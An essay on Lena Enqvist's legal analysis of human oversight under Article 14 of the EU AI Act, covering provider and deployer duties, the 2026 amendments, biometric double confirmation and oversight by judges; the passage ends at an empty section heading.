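# Lena Enqvist on human oversight in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

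## Enqvist's article and the law it examines

In European Union (EU) law on artificial intelligence (AI), human oversight means that people can monitor an AI system while it runs, correct its output and stop it. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires the makers of certain systems to make this possible. In *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, the Swedish legal scholar Lena Enqvist (2023) studied the draft version of this requirement, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in April 2021. Enqvist asked what people would have to oversee, when they would have to do it, and who those people would be.

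Enqvist thought the proposal would introduce the "first general and sharp worded human oversight requirement" for AI systems in European law. But Enqvist found gaps and unclear passages in it, and warned against trusting providers too much. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The proposal relied on providers to build or specify the means for other people to oversee their systems.

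Enqvist is an associate professor of law at Umeå University in Sweden and specialises in administrative law, which governs how public authorities take decisions and how people can challenge them. Umeå University's page *Lena Enqvist* lists research on automation and AI in public services, including a project on human agency and the rule of law in semi-automated decisions. Someone with this background would naturally ask who holds power and who answers for it. Suppose a social insurance office refuses a sickness benefit. An administrative lawyer wants to know who took the decision, what law gave them the power to take it, and where the applicant can appeal. If software proposed the refusal and an official clicked to accept it, even the question of who took the decision is hard to answer, because the official may have lacked the time or information to reach a different one.

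EU policy papers had discussed human oversight for some years before the Commission put it in a draft law. Griesel and Matschak (2025) trace this history in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*. The Commission's 2018 AI strategy did not yet use the term. An expert group set up by the Commission described human oversight in more detail in its ethics guidelines, and a 2020 Commission White Paper gave examples: a person approves each output before it takes effect, a person reviews it afterwards, a person monitors the system live and can switch it off, or designers build in limits at which control passes to a person.

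None of these papers was legally binding. At that stage, Koulu (2020) argued in *Human Control over Automation* that EU policy ignored earlier research on the shortcomings of human control over automation. Koulu also warned that basic objections would be harder to press once oversight defined legal rights and duties. Three years later, Enqvist examined a text that would use oversight to define such rights and duties.

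### Which systems, and which people

The Act regulates AI by risk. It bans a few practices, places strict requirements on high-risk systems, and mainly requires transparency from other systems that interact with people. Article 14 is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. The duty that Enqvist called general therefore applies across sectors but excludes many AI systems, such as ordinary spam filters.

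An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first is that it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those on medical devices or toys, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product. Software that looks for tumours in scans is a typical case.

The second way is through a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that the list covers education, the administration of justice, and decisions about employment and creditworthiness. Griesel and Matschak also mention biometric identification and the running of critical infrastructure, and point out that the Commission can extend the list.

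Providers have some influence over whether these rules apply to their systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, an AI system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that the provider intends solely for convenience or better performance does not have a safety function. A provider whose system falls within a listed use can also conclude, under certain conditions, that the system poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must then document that assessment and register the system in an EU database, but Article 14 does not apply to the system.

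The Act divides the work between two main roles, the provider and the deployer. If a bank buys software to score loan applicants, the company that developed the software is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The Act defines a deployer as an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. The employee the bank assigns to watch over the scores is called the overseer here, because the Act uses only a longer description. An organisation can hold both main roles, as when a tax agency builds a system for its own staff.

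Enqvist's text used "user" where the Act uses "deployer". According to Griesel and Matschak, the European Parliament changed the word to distinguish these professional users from private people on the internet.

### Article 14 in outline

In the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated version of the law as of 27 July 2026, the duty takes up five paragraphs:

1. The design of a high-risk system must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use.
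2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the deployer uses the system for its intended purpose and under misuse that one could reasonably foresee.
3. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider either builds them into the system, where this is technically feasible, or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both.
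4. The system must reach the deployer in a form that gives overseers five abilities, from understanding its limits to stopping it.
5. Where a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if it considers the rule disproportionate there.

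The loan applicant does not appear in any of the five. Article 14 places duties on those who make and use the system, but gives the person affected nothing to invoke directly.

### The older rule on automated decisions

An earlier EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), did start from the person affected by the decision. Its Article 22, which has applied since 2018, gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is a bank that rejects online loan applications with no employee involved. But such decisions are lawful if a contract requires them, legislation authorises them, or the person has explicitly agreed. When the bank relies on a contract or on consent, the applicant can still demand that a human intervene.

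The two rules can apply to the same loan decision, but their requirements differ. Article 22 depends on whether a machine decided alone, regardless of how good the machine is. Article 14 requires effective oversight of a high-risk system even when a person takes every final decision. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that, as worded, Article 22 depends only on whether a human took part, so an employee who approves every output without thinking could satisfy it. A well-prepared overseer under Article 14, who steps in only when something goes wrong, may protect people better.

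This is a fair reading of the words, but the courts have made Article 22 harder to sidestep than the words suggest. In the *SCHUFA* case, about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A lender therefore cannot count on a human signature at the end to take the whole process outside Article 22. The Commission has since proposed changes to the GDPR as well, but those were still under negotiation after the AI Act's amendment took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

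### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Much of the debate about Article 14 uses three phrases that do not occur in it. The Commission's expert group defined them in its ethics guidelines, and Griesel and Matschak set out the definitions:

- With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The expert group itself thought this neither possible nor desirable in many cases.
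- With a human on the loop, a person can intervene while designers are developing the system, and monitors it once it runs.
- With a human in command, a person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it at all.

At the bank, an employee is in the loop if they decide each application after seeing the score. A supervisor is on the loop if they watch a stream of automatic decisions and can halt or reverse them. A manager is in command if they decide, for example, that the bank will not use the software for applicants with unusual incomes.

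The boundary between the first two is blurry in the expert group's version, since someone who monitors a system may also be able to intervene in any single decision. Baum and Laux distinguish them more sharply by asking whether the system still produces a decision if the human does nothing. If it doesn't, the human is a gate and in the loop; if it does, the human is a switch and on the loop. They apply this test to a well-known scale that ranks automation by how much authority the machine has. At level five the computer acts if a person approves, and at level six it acts unless a person objects within a set time. These levels are only one step apart on the scale, but if the person has fallen asleep, the computer does nothing at level five and goes ahead at level six.

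Baum and Laux place the overseer on the loop, and add that an overseer must also have the preparation and the means to reduce risks substantially. They say, however, that they are proposing a general vocabulary and not interpreting the Act's terms, and Article 14 does not separate the two positions as neatly as they do. Its fourth paragraph expressly covers systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers, who are in the loop. *Judges-in-the-loop?* discusses such a case, in which courts that use high-risk decision-support systems may give the oversight role to the judges who already review each output. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both positions, but they see a conflict of roles, because that person has to check a process while being part of it.

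The fifth paragraph is even harder to classify as human-on-the-loop oversight. Two people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, so no action follows if they do nothing. By Baum and Laux's test, this is a gate, and it is the only one that Article 14 prescribes. For other systems, the law leaves open whether to use a gate. Griesel and Matschak regret this, and note that legislators dropped the White Paper's idea of having a person validate outputs before they take effect. They do find an element of the human-in-command approach in the overseer's power to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system. None of the five paragraphs includes the expert group's wider task of weighing a system's effects on society.

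### When the duty applies

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, to apply in stages. The requirements for the uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, the EU did so because the technical standards that providers need to show compliance were late, as were the national arrangements for supervision and for checking systems. Under the amended Article 113, the high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. As of December 2026, no provider has had to comply with Article 14.

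The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. The European Commission marks new and amended passages in its consolidated text, and none of the article's five paragraphs is marked. Some related rules did change. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI; they must now take measures to support the development of that knowledge. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, machinery is no longer subject to the full high-risk regime, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the separate EU law on machines. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit individual requirements of the Act where product law already gives equivalent protection. Oversight is one of those requirements, so the oversight rules for some products may come from outside Article 14.

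## What must be overseen, and when

Enqvist first asked what people would have to oversee. Under Article 14(1), it is the high-risk AI system while it is in use. To oversee it, they need to know specifically what to look at and what would count as a problem, and Articles 14(2) and 14(4) give more detail on this.

### Risks to people

Article 14(2) covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so wasted money alone does not count. If a benefits agency's software approves too many claims, the immediate loss falls on the budget, whereas a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent. But a mistaken approval can also hurt the claimant later, when the agency demands the money back, as the European Commission noted in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

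Which risks count also depends on the system's intended purpose. The provider sets this purpose, including the context and conditions of use, in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider might be tempted to describe it narrowly, but in the European Commission's view, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote them.

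Oversight must also cover foreseeable misuse, which lies outside the intended purpose. Suppose a provider sells software that sorts claims by urgency, and an overworked office begins to treat a low urgency score as a reason to refuse a claim. The provider didn't intend this but could have foreseen it, so the oversight measures must address it.

Article 14(2) adds that oversight matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. The overseer is therefore left with the remaining risks, which may well come from the faults that are hardest to see, since a provider that could reliably detect a fault would normally have fixed it or built in a check.

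### Five abilities

Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable an overseer to do. The first is to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation well enough to notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. At a benefits agency, this could mean knowing that the developers trained the system on few claims from self-employed people, and checking whether it does worse on those claims.

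Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. If the number 72 appears next to a claim, an official has to know whether it is a probability, a rank, or a measure of how closely the claim resembles claims refused earlier.

Under Article 14, overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, especially when the system gives information or recommendations to people making decisions. The article does not require them to succeed in resisting this bias, which would be much harder to ensure than awareness.

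The other two abilities are powers to act. In any particular situation, the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. A safe halt is harder to picture for benefits software than for a machine with moving parts, because stopping the software does harm if payments stop too. The waiting claims would presumably have to go to officials.

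The first two paragraphs of Article 14 passed from the proposal into the Act almost word for word. Legislators changed more in the fourth:

| Subject | Proposal of 2021 | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations | "properly understand" the "relevant" ones |
| Anomalies | detect and address them "as soon as possible" | detect and address them; no mention of speed |
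| Interpretation | consider "in particular" the system's characteristics and the available tools | consider, "for example", the available tools |
| Stopping | a stop button or similar procedure | the same, but the system must halt "in a safe state" |
| Extent of the duty | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate" |

Dropping "fully" was sensible, because not even the developers of a large machine-learning model fully understand it, and providers could not have met the proposal's standard if it were taken literally. "Properly" is achievable, though it leaves open how much understanding is enough. The loss of "as soon as possible" may matter more in practice, because no other phrase in the paragraph dealt with speed, and an overseer who takes three months to find a fault has still detected it.

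Both versions describe abilities but don't require the overseer to use them. A system that nobody ever overrides can still satisfy Article 14(4). Whether someone has to pay attention depends on the deployer's duties, which are set out elsewhere in the Act.

### Single outputs, the whole system, or its effects

Article 14 does not specify whether an overseer should check each output, the system's overall behaviour or its effects on people.

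Suppose a benefits agency uses software that recommends approval or refusal on 6,000 claims a month, and ten officials make the decisions. If they spend four minutes reading each file, that takes 400 hours, or 40 hours per official. Suppose also that 600 of the claimants belong to a minority and that, after an update, the software recommends refusing 30% of them, compared with 20% of everyone else. If the officials follow the recommendations, they refuse 180 minority claimants that month, instead of the 120 they would have refused at the 20% rate.

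Each official sees about 60 of these claimants and refuses 18 instead of 12. Six extra refusals among 600 files are easy to miss, could be due to chance, and may each look defensible. But someone who compares refusal rates for the whole agency at the end of the month will find the gap in far less than 400 hours, and chance would almost never produce such a gap at that scale.

The monthly comparison also misses individual errors, such as the software misreading a medical certificate, which someone reading the file might notice. A gap does not prove discrimination either, because the minority claimants may have sent in more incomplete applications, and someone has to open the files to find that out.

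The agency also needs to know who belongs to the minority. If ethnicity or health defines the group, the GDPR prohibits using such data unless an exception applies. Enqvist (2024) discussed this difficulty in *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation*. The February 2024 version of the Act, which Enqvist used, permits using the data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias in high-risk systems, but Enqvist noted that "strictly necessary" still lacked a precise interpretation.

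Article 14 contains wording that supports either kind of check. The abilities to interpret and override concern an output, and the override applies "in any particular situation", which suggests reviewing a single case. The ability to monitor concerns the system's operation and unexpected performance, which an official often cannot judge from one case. *Recital 73*, in the Act's preamble, covers effects on people through the aim that a system's "impacts are addressed over the system's lifecycle". The matching recital in the proposal mentioned only oversight of the system's functioning. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

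The most convincing reading is that the duty covers all three, because it is meant to reduce risks to fundamental rights and some of those risks show up only in the aggregate. Oversight that could never have found the 60 extra refusals is hard to call effective. Still, a provider could argue that it had complied by enabling officials to understand and override every recommendation, and no sentence in Article 14 plainly refutes this.

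It is also unclear whether oversight has purposes beyond reducing risk. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) wrote that people expect overseers to make systems more accurate and safer, but also to ensure respect for human values and foster trust in the technology. Article 14(2) mentions safety directly. It covers fairness indirectly through fundamental rights, which include non-discrimination, although the law does not treat every unfair result as discrimination.

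It is less clear whether oversight is also meant to protect human autonomy. The Commission's expert group linked the two in its ethics guidelines, but Article 14 does not mention autonomy. If a system's recommendations were so accurate and unbiased that officials followed every one, this would be a problem only if oversight exists for more than reducing risk. If it also exists so that people govern decisions about people, the officials would have given up a role that good results do not replace. The wording of Article 14 favours the narrower view that oversight exists only to reduce risk. Anyone who wanted to include autonomy would have to rely on a fundamental right such as human dignity.

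### Before, during and after

Enqvist's second question was when oversight has to happen. People can act while the provider is designing the system, while it runs, just before an output takes effect, or afterwards.

Article 14 is firmest about design, because the provider must settle the oversight measures, including a usable interface, before selling the system or putting it into service. At this stage, the provider is only preparing for others to oversee the system.

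The Act requires that people can monitor the system throughout the period of use, but it does not specify how often they must look. Watching a screen all day and reading a report every Friday both count as monitoring. The frequency has to follow from the requirements that oversight be effective and match the risks. If a machine can injure someone within seconds, a weekly report comes too late to prevent the harm. For benefits claims, a weekly report might be adequate, as long as someone can still correct the decisions.

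It is less clear whether Article 14 requires that overseers be able to intervene before an output takes effect. They must be able to disregard or override an output, but outside biometric identification, the system does not have to wait for them. In the invented agency, the software only advises, so its output has no effect until an official acts on it. If the software issued decisions itself, the provider could argue that officials can still reverse them. That argument is weak where reversal is impossible, as when a patient has already received the wrong dose of medicine. Effective oversight of such a system arguably requires a check beforehand, but this is an inference from the word "effectively" in Article 14.

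Article 14 lets overseers reverse an output afterwards but does not require anyone to look for outputs that need reversing. It does not mention sampling old decisions or comparing results between groups. A monthly comparison of this kind would be a sensible oversight measure, and a provider may specify it, but the article does not require it. The Act has a separate chapter on monitoring after a system has gone on sale.

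More detailed rules may still come. Harmonised standards, European technical standards whose users are presumed to comply with the Act, could specify how often to monitor or what to review. By October 2026, only one standard on high-risk systems, covering quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service has since updated. The European Commission also plans guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems.

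### Automation without AI

These duties apply only to software that counts as AI under the Act. Enqvist's 2024 article compared two kinds of software that benefits agencies use. One kind follows prewritten rules and decides claims with no official involved. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency handles around 65 to 71 percent of parental-benefit cases this way. The software checks each condition against the evidence, decides the claim and notifies the parent. The other kind uses machine learning to find patterns in data such as past decisions, and helps officials decide.

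Enqvist thought that rule-based systems would probably fall outside the Act, though this would depend on how each system works. The Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and legislators wanted to exclude simpler software that agencies have used for years. Machine-learning systems meet the definition, and Enqvist expected most of those that assess whether people qualify for benefits to be high-risk.

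Oddly, the provider has to make human oversight possible when an official takes the final decision with the help of machine learning, but Article 14 probably does not apply when written rules determine the decision and no official takes part.

The difference exists because people can read a written rule and compare it with the law, whereas a machine-learning system may give weight to legally irrelevant facts in ways that are hard to discover. But simple rules can also do damage on a large scale. Enqvist cited Robodebt, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by averaging people's incomes and sent out around 433,000 faulty notices before the government scrapped it in 2020. Such a calculation would probably not count as AI under the Act. An EU agency that used one would be governed mainly by the GDPR, which requires any national law authorising such automated decisions to contain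 suitable safeguards.

### Adding a human reviewer

A provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by placing an official between its machine-learning software and the decision, according to draft guidelines that the European Commission published for consultation in May 2026. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system whose intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, so that oversight cannot also exempt them from being classified as high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

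The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit, so the invented agency's software would count too. The same goes for software that flags sickness-benefit claims for possible fraud. A case handler then investigates and decides, but the flag alone can delay or suspend a claim.

This broad approach addresses a concern in Enqvist's 2024 article. Enqvist argued that support systems can shape decisions that officials formally take, especially if the output starts to replace the officials' own assessment. A narrow reading of the benefits category would cover only the software's direct part in the decision, not this influence.

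Human involvement can still matter indirectly, because what people do around the software can help to show that its own task is limited enough for the exemption for systems without significant risk. A provider can use this exemption if its software only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has completed, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The exemption is never available for profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate such things as someone's health or economic situation. According to the European Commission, software that gives a specific recommendation on a case is also not merely preparatory.

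The agency could use a second AI tool for its monthly comparison without that tool being high-risk. The Commission gives the example of software that looks for patterns in eligibility checks officials have completed, but does not propose outcomes on live cases or evaluate staff. If such a tool leads the agency to revisit a decision, a person must carry out a "meaningful and comprehensive" review that also considers what the first official took into account.

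Enqvist was unsure whether SAMU, a Swedish machine-learning system, was high-risk. It points officials to the passages in a medical certificate that bear on a claimant's ability to work. The Commission's draft guidelines do not clearly settle the matter. The Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports for a case handler, but not software that sorts material into "useful" and "less useful" for the human assessment, and highlighting relevant passages does a little of both.

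The exemption for summaries relies on careful human checking, but it removes the provider's duty under Article 14 to make that checking possible and to help the case handler stay aware of automation bias. One of the European Commission's reasons for the exemption is that the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But a busy handler may read only the summary, and if it omits a diagnosis, the omission can decide the case.

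## Who must oversee, and how much depends on the provider

Enqvist's third question was who has to oversee a high-risk system. Article 14 mentions only "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", and it places its duties on the provider, who may never meet these people. The provider chooses the oversight measures, the deployer picks the overseers, and the overseers work with what the other two have given them.

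### From the provider to the overseer

Suppose again that a benefits agency buys software that recommends approving or refusing claims. Before the sale, the provider must decide which oversight measures suit the system. It can build some into the software, such as a screen showing which facts most influenced a recommendation. It can specify others for the agency to carry out, such as a second reading of every refusal, and must describe them in the instructions for use.

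Under the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 14(3), either type is enough, so the provider has some room to write an instruction instead of programming a control. It may prefer the instruction because it would have to pay for the control, while the agency pays the officials who do the second reading. But software that needs many staff is harder to sell, so the provider also has a reason to ask for little oversight of any kind.

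Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the agency, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It decides which officials to use, how many, and how much time they get. It must follow the provider's instructions, so it can't drop a required measure it finds pointless, but it can add its own.

Overseers have the least control over how oversight works. They can set aside a recommendation or stop the system, but they don't choose what the screen shows or how many files they are given. The Act also places no duties on them personally. An official who accepts every recommendation without reading it may be breaking national administrative law or an employment contract, but under the Act the authorities would have to act against the agency or the provider.

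### When the provider chooses badly

Oversight measures can be poor in general or unsuited to a particular office. A provider might assume that officials have twenty minutes for each claim when the agency allows them four. It might also sell the same software in several countries whose laws give officials different amounts of discretion. Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires the provider to consider the training it can expect deployers to have and the presumable context of use, but does not require it to visit the office or ask the staff.

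An agency that notices the problem can add reviewers or stop using the system. If it has reason to think that the system may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. This protects against bad instructions only if the agency notices the risk, and Article 26 requires the agency to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions don't mention comparing refusal rates between groups, the agency may never find that the rates differ.

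Changing the software is riskier for the agency. Under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system takes on all of a provider's duties. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes changes that the original provider did not plan for and that affect compliance with the high-risk requirements. Oversight is one of those requirements, so an agency that reworks a confusing oversight screen could become the provider, even if the new screen is better. An agency might well keep the bad screen to avoid this. It still makes sense that whoever changes a system should answer for it, and the original provider must help by supplying documentation and disclosing known failure modes.

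Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen describe how Danish authorities came to depend on their suppliers. Private companies win the contracts to build public digital systems, and the authorities rarely run or maintain the systems themselves. Parts of the public sector, including tax administration, lost much of their knowledge of the technology and control over it. Some authorities had to abandon systems they had bought, at great cost, because using them was incompatible with basic legal duties such as documentation and public access. The cases concern digital systems in general, which the Act did not govern, but they show that a supplier can misjudge the law its customer has to follow, and that the customer may know too little about the system to catch the mistake in time.

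### Enqvist's warning about providers

The proposal supports Enqvist's warning against "vesting too much trust in providers". The provider could choose the oversight measures without consulting the people who would use them, and judge for itself which ones were feasible and appropriate. Laux similarly found that the proposal left developers' oversight duties underdefined. The proposal also tied the user's duties to the provider's instructions, so a bad choice by the provider would affect everyone further down the chain.

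Enqvist's later lecture, *Between Legal and (Non) Responsible AI*, gives a further reason for caution, from administrative law. It distinguishes explaining an output from giving legal reasons for a decision. An explanation covers how the system works, what influenced the output and where it is uncertain. Legal reasons identify the relevant facts and the rule, and show why the outcome follows.

Suppose the software recommends refusing a claim, and the screen shows that the claimant's frequent changes of address weighed most. The official understands the recommendation but still has no ground for refusal, because the law on the benefit may not treat changes of address as relevant. As Enqvist pointed out, a compliant system does not always support or produce lawful decisions. A provider could therefore satisfy Article 14 with a clear and accurate explanation that does little to help the official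 write the refusal letter.

### Providers check their own work

Trust in providers matters more because, for most of the uses listed in Annex III, nobody else checks their choices before the sale. Every high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. According to the German technology association VDE, providers of Annex III systems other than biometric ones generally do this through internal control, without a notified body (an outside organisation officially authorised to carry out such checks).

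Under the procedure in *Annex VI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the provider verifies its own quality management system and checks its technical documentation against the high-risk requirements. It also confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then declares that the system conforms and affixes the CE marking.

So the company that decided a second reading was unnecessary also decides whether that decision was right. This hardly matters for some requirements, since anyone can see whether a system has a stop button. But the provider has to use judgement to decide whether the measures match the risks, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

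The rules are stricter for biometric systems. Their providers can use internal control only if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt. Regulated products such as medical devices go through the checks in their own product laws. An outside body will therefore check software that looks for tumours, but not software that recommends refusing sickness benefit.

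Authorities can still step in later. A provider must demonstrate compliance if an authority makes a reasoned request, and people affected by a system can complain to the authorities. Fines for breaching most duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, although each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. These powers give providers a reason to be careful, but an authority will probably use them only after something has gone wrong, and poor oversight can go unnoticed for a long time.

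Hirvonen and Westerling, in *Beyond Human Oversight*, compared Article 14 of the proposal with Article 17, on quality management. They argued that legislators should focus on mandatory quality management for public administration, meaning organised procedures for designing, testing and correcting systems. Individual officials would then have less to do. But Article 17 also places its duties on the provider, so an agency that buys its software would depend on the provider just as much.

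### The case for relying on providers

The best reply to Enqvist is that somebody has to design the means of oversight, and the provider is in the best position to do it because it has the training data, the test results and the code. An agency can't build a reliable explanation for a model it can't inspect, and a control the provider builds once can serve hundreds of buyers. Product-safety law, on which the EU modelled much of the Act, takes the same approach. The maker of a circular saw has to fit the guard, and few people would want each workshop to design its own. The Danish experience also supports this reply, because authorities that no longer understand their systems could hardly take over the design.

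This is convincing for measures inside the software, but less so for measures the deployer has to carry out. A saw is dangerous in much the same way in every workshop, whereas the possible harm from welfare benefits software depends on national law, the claimants and the time officials have. The agency knows more about all of these than the provider does. Enqvist's objection to "too much" trust is compatible with leaving the design to providers. Her criticism is strongest where the deployer has no duty to check whether the provider's measures are good enough.

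Enqvist has since returned to the subject of design in *Towards ‘Oversight by Design’*, an editorial written with Motzfeldt and Suksi (2025) for the *European Review of Digital Administration and Law*. It discusses the legal foundations for effective oversight in automated public administration. The same issue contains an article by Enqvist and Motzfeldt. In its ordinary sense, oversight by design means deciding how people will oversee a system before its developers finish building it. Article 14(3) already requires this of providers, but a public authority must also follow administrative law, which the provider may not have considered.

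### What the Act added for deployers

Between the proposal and the Act, legislators gave deployers more to do:

| Subject | User, Article 29 of the proposal | Deployer, Article 26 of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers | no duty to assign anyone | must assign people with competence, training, authority and support |
| Input data under its control | must be relevant | must also be sufficiently representative |
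| Risk despite correct use | inform the provider or distributor; suspend use | also inform the market surveillance authority |
| Workers | no duty to inform them | employers must inform them and their representatives before using the system at work |
| People subject to decisions | no duty to inform them | must inform them if an Annex III system makes or assists the decision |

The first row matters most. Under the proposal's preamble, the provider's measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that overseers had competence, training and authority. But a software company can't guarantee the training of another organisation's staff. The Act gives this task to the deployer, which can guarantee the training of its own staff, and so closes the proposal's clearest gap on the question of "by whom".

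"Authority" should mean that an official can reject a recommendation without a manager's permission. "Support" is vaguer, and Article 26 does not specify how much time or staff it includes. The Act treats banks as having met their duty to monitor the system if they follow the internal governance rules in financial services law.

Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the proposal did not contain. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to set prices and assess risks in life and health insurance. Before first using a system listed in Annex III, they must describe:

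- how, for how long and how often they will use it
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harm it could do to them
- how they will carry out the oversight measures
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

This adds local knowledge that the provider lacks. If the agency writes down that officials have four minutes per claim, it may discover before launch that the provider's measures take twenty minutes.

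But the agency has to describe its oversight "according to the instructions for use", and Article 27 does not require it to assess whether those instructions are adequate. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, which would make it depend on the provider's judgement again. It must notify the market surveillance authority of the results but does not need approval. The duty also does not apply to most private employers that use AI to select job applicants. Hospitals do not have to assess tumour-detection software if it is high-risk only because it is a regulated medical device.

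The July 2026 amendment made the assessment easier to complete. In the earlier version, shown in the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment had to complement any data protection impact assessment that the GDPR required. Deployers can now refer to the data protection assessment or copy relevant parts of it. This avoids duplicate work, but a data protection assessment may include little about whether officials have the time and authority to reject a recommendation.

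Mir, in *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law*, called the final law "a remarkable step forward" for public authorities' use of AI, but found some of its solutions questionable. The praise seems right for the rules on choosing and preparing overseers. Article 27 also partly makes up for what providers do not know about where a system will be used. But the provider still chooses the oversight measures and, for most uses in Annex III, assesses its own choice, so these parts of Enqvist's criticism also apply to the final Act.

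### Two people for a biometric match

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) gives the provider less choice, because two people must separately confirm each match before the deployer acts on it. A stadium might use such a system to look for banned fans. A system that only confirms that an employee is who they claim to be does not count as remote biometric identification.

The provider's measures must ensure this double check. The software could, for example, withhold a person's details until two employees have logged in and approved the match. According to Recital 73, one of the two employees can be the person operating the system, and they can work for different organisations.

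The proposal also required two people, but the word "separately" is new, and it makes a large difference. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly confirm one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one false match in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the rate stays at one in ten. Even people who work separately may make the same mistake because they are looking at the same blurry picture, so the real benefit would probably be smaller than if their errors were independent.

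The Act also lets EU or national law lift the two-person rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. The proposal that Enqvist read had no such exception, so the Act protects people less on this point. A police patrol may have to act within minutes, with no second trained person on duty. But a false match can lead to an arrest, and if national law allows the exception, the police could detain someone after a single check, while a stadium would need two before turning away a fan.

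When the police search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person, Article 26 still generally requires authorisation from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions courts can review. They must request it before the search or within 48 hours. They also may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output. However, the court or authority decides only whether the police may run the search, not whether the face in the footage belongs to the person they later arrest.

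### Judges as overseers

Judges are an unusual case because the deployer has limited power over them. Annex III covers AI systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. A court that uses such a system is the deployer and must assign overseers. It may choose as overseers the judges who use the system, and *Judges-in-the-loop?* considers this case.

Article 26 requires overseers to have authority, and judges have more of it than almost any other overseer, since only a higher court can overturn their decisions. But because judges are professionally independent, the court's management may not tell them how to decide a case. A benefits agency can check whether its officials read the files and can retrain those who accept every recommendation. If a court's president questioned judges who rarely followed the system's recommendations, those judges might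 start following them to avoid trouble.

The provider's instructions raise a similar problem. The court must take measures to ensure it uses the system as instructed. If the provider instructed judges to look at a recommendation before reading the file, a private company would be influencing how they reason about a case. According to the Act's preamble, AI can support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, so courts have good reason to examine such instructions before they buy a system.

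Judges also see mainly their own cases, so they may miss a pattern across the whole court. A judge who stopped the system would also stop it for colleagues. To address this, a court could give each judge full control over the outputs in their own cases and have a separate group, perhaps including judges from another court, monitor the system across all cases without reporting how individual judges had decided. Article 26 leaves room for this, because it lets deployers organise their own staff as long as they carry out the provider's measures. This division would also reduce the conflict of roles that Baum and Laux saw in a person who checks a process while taking part in it.

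## Whether the required oversight can work, and how to check it

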